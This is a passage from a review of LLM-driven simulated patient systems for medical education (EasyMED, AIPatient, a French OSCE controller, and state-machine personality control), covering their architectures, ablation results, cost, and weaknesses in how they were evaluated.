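EasyMED, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, separates the decision about what to reveal from the wording. At turn t, an auxiliary agent A assigns the learner's question q to one of the 31 types, and a patient agent P writes the reply r:

$$i_t = A(q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = P(i_t, q_t, H_{t-1} \mid E)$$

Here i is the question type, H is the conversation so far, and E is the patient's record. The patient agent first looks up the fact that matches the question type, then puts it into words. If a doctor asks Ellen when her pain began, the type is "onset" and the agent retrieves only the date, so nothing in that fact prompts it to mention her drinking. However, a model still writes the sentence, as in the hybrid SOPHIE.

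Zhang and colleagues tested this on 58 cases from textbooks for standardized patients. They gave each system the doctor's questions from the textbooks, and GPT-4o scored the replies on eight criteria.

| Patient | Discloses only what the doctor asked for | Fits the case | Patient-like manner | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies from the textbooks | 98.5 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 97.3 |
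| EasyMED | 98.2 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 96.0 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 88.9 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 89.5 |

EasyMED's replies scored close to the human ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with only a prompt scored just two points lower than EasyMED. Gemini beat GPT-4o by more than five points, so the choice of model mattered more than the added structure. EasyMED led Gemini by less than half a point on patient-like manner, the criterion closest to role confusion. The questions were fixed in advance, so the test did not show how the virtual patients respond when a student falls silent.

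Zhang and colleagues cite no results for EasyMED without its auxiliary agent, though they credit that agent with the largest gains and call their evidence an ablation, meaning a test that removes one part to see what it contributes. The comparison with Gemini changes the whole system, so it cannot show what sorting the questions contributed.

Fourteen students completed a trial of EasyMED. Half practised with EasyMED for two weeks and half with human actors, then the groups swapped. In the first two weeks, examination scores rose by 15.5 points with EasyMED and 12.2 with the actors. Because each group had only seven students and their gains varied so much, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +12 points, so EasyMED could be somewhat worse than practice with actors or much better. EasyMED cost about $0.73 per session, compared with $53 for the actors.

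#### A patient backed by a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links, such as one from a patient to a symptom and another from the symptom to its duration. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,500 hospital records for AIPatient, the system described in *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*. If a student asks how long the patient's chest has been sore, one agent restates the question in general terms and another turns it into a database query. The program retrieves the answer ("6–8 months"), a checker confirms that it fits the question, and a final agent rewrites it in the patient's voice.

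In an ablation, Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and asked 524 questions about the records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Overall | Symptoms | Medical history | Family and social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph and no agents | 68.9 | 64.3 | 53.5 | 13.3 |
| Graph and query agent only | 82.6 | 88.8 | 25.8 | 60.0 |
| Same, with worked examples in the prompt | 92.9 | 90.5 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
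| Same, with the retrieval and abstraction agents | 94.2 | 91.2 | 87.1 | 85.6 |

The graph and its query agent raised overall accuracy by about 14 points, and worked examples added another 10. The two further agents added only about one point overall, though they helped considerably with medical history. The graph had at first lowered accuracy in that category from 53.5% to 25.8%, perhaps because a badly formed query returns nothing, whereas a model that reads text can still find an approximate answer. The article's main text does not specify what patient information the plain model received, so the first row may understate what a model with the full record could do.

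The accuracy figures also come from an earlier stage, when two researchers compared the retrieved results with the correct answers before the final agent turned them into the speech the student sees. Yu and colleagues then tested whether the patient's personality caused facts to be lost in this rewriting, and found a median loss of 2%. They did not report how often the rewriting added facts or whether it ever produced a doctor's line. The graph also contains errors, because a language model extracted it from the records.

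Twenty medical students compared AIPatient with trained volunteers through a text interface that hid which was which. They rated AIPatient higher for believable emotions (4.37 compared with 3.74 out of 5). AIPatient also scored higher for following the script without contradictions (4.32 compared with 4.08), but the difference was too small to be reliable. Some students found AIPatient wordy and less responsive to unusual questions.

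#### Checking and correcting each reply

In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) applied the control after the reply was generated. An OSCE is an examination in which medical students move between short simulated consultations. The researchers recorded 240 eight-minute practice consultations in which students played the doctor, the patient and the examiner. They then built a virtual patient for the same kind of exercise and had language models play both sides of 792 further conversations.

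A controller model scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the patient's file. If the score is below 8, a second model corrects the listed errors and the controller scores the reply again, up to three times. The controller's instructions include a rule that the patient does not reason like a doctor or suggest diagnoses or treatments, which partly covers role confusion.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the patient, the controller sent back only 3.6% of replies, and correction raised the score in 79.5% of those cases. Bonzi and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected replies were role errors. They measured "role adherence" only for the model that played the doctor.

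Their ablation shows small and uneven effects. The main measure was the share of the patient's file that came up in the conversation.

| Model playing the patient | No added control | With checking | With checking and retrieval from the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 47.4% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | 44.7% | 42.4% |

This measure is a poor guide to the errors that the controller is supposed to prevent. A patient who volunteers everything would score well, and one who contradicts the file could score as high as one who does not. Bonzi and colleagues note that telling the doctor everything is not desirable in these examinations. The controller's scores are not a fair test either, because they also guided the correction. No study has yet had students practise with the system.

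#### State machines for the patient's mood

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by explicit rules. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, used one to control a virtual patient's personality, with five levels of dominance and five of warmth. GPT-4.1 mini rates the tone of each user message, and the program updates the probability of each level. The chosen levels determine which description of the patient's manner goes into the prompt, and GPT-4.1 then writes the reply.

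Forty people tried to arrange an appointment with a virtual patient who was domineering and unfriendly at first. On average, the patient became warmer as users treated it kindly, as the designers intended for de-escalation training. The study had no comparison group without the state machine, and a chat model might have become warmer anyway, since developers train such models to be agreeable.

The program's transitions depend on how accurately it interprets the user. On 109 test messages, GPT-4.1 mini matched the experts' exact rating of warmth at most 29% of the time and their exact rating of dominance at most 10% of the time. The states also cover only the patient's manner, so they do not affect whether the patient invents a symptom or takes over the doctor's role.

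### The cost in naturalness

Pre-written replies made the early SOPHIE repetitive, but designs in which a language model words the replies seem to lose little naturalness. GPT-4o rated EasyMED's language at 97.5, above Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt (93.2) and the human replies (95.1). In the French system, Claude Haiku 4.5's naturalness score rose slightly with checking, from 3.42 to 3.57 out of 5.

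These scores deserve little weight because a language model gave them. When Bonzi and colleagues compared their model judge with human raters on 12 conversations, the two sets of naturalness ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). The human raters hardly agreed with one another either. Ratings from learners are more useful, and learners complained about wordiness in AIPatient and stock phrases in the hybrid SOPHIE.

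The five-agent framework shows that extra structure can make a virtual patient more talkative. When asked whether the gums bled heavily, the single-model patient said there was only a little blood after brushing and that it soon stopped. The five-agent patient added that even light contact sometimes caused bleeding, and wondered whether it could be inflammation. Physicians rated the five-agent patient's role-play slightly higher overall, with 39.7 out of 40 compared with 38.8. But a student who is supposed to find out what makes the bleeding worse learns more from the shorter answer.
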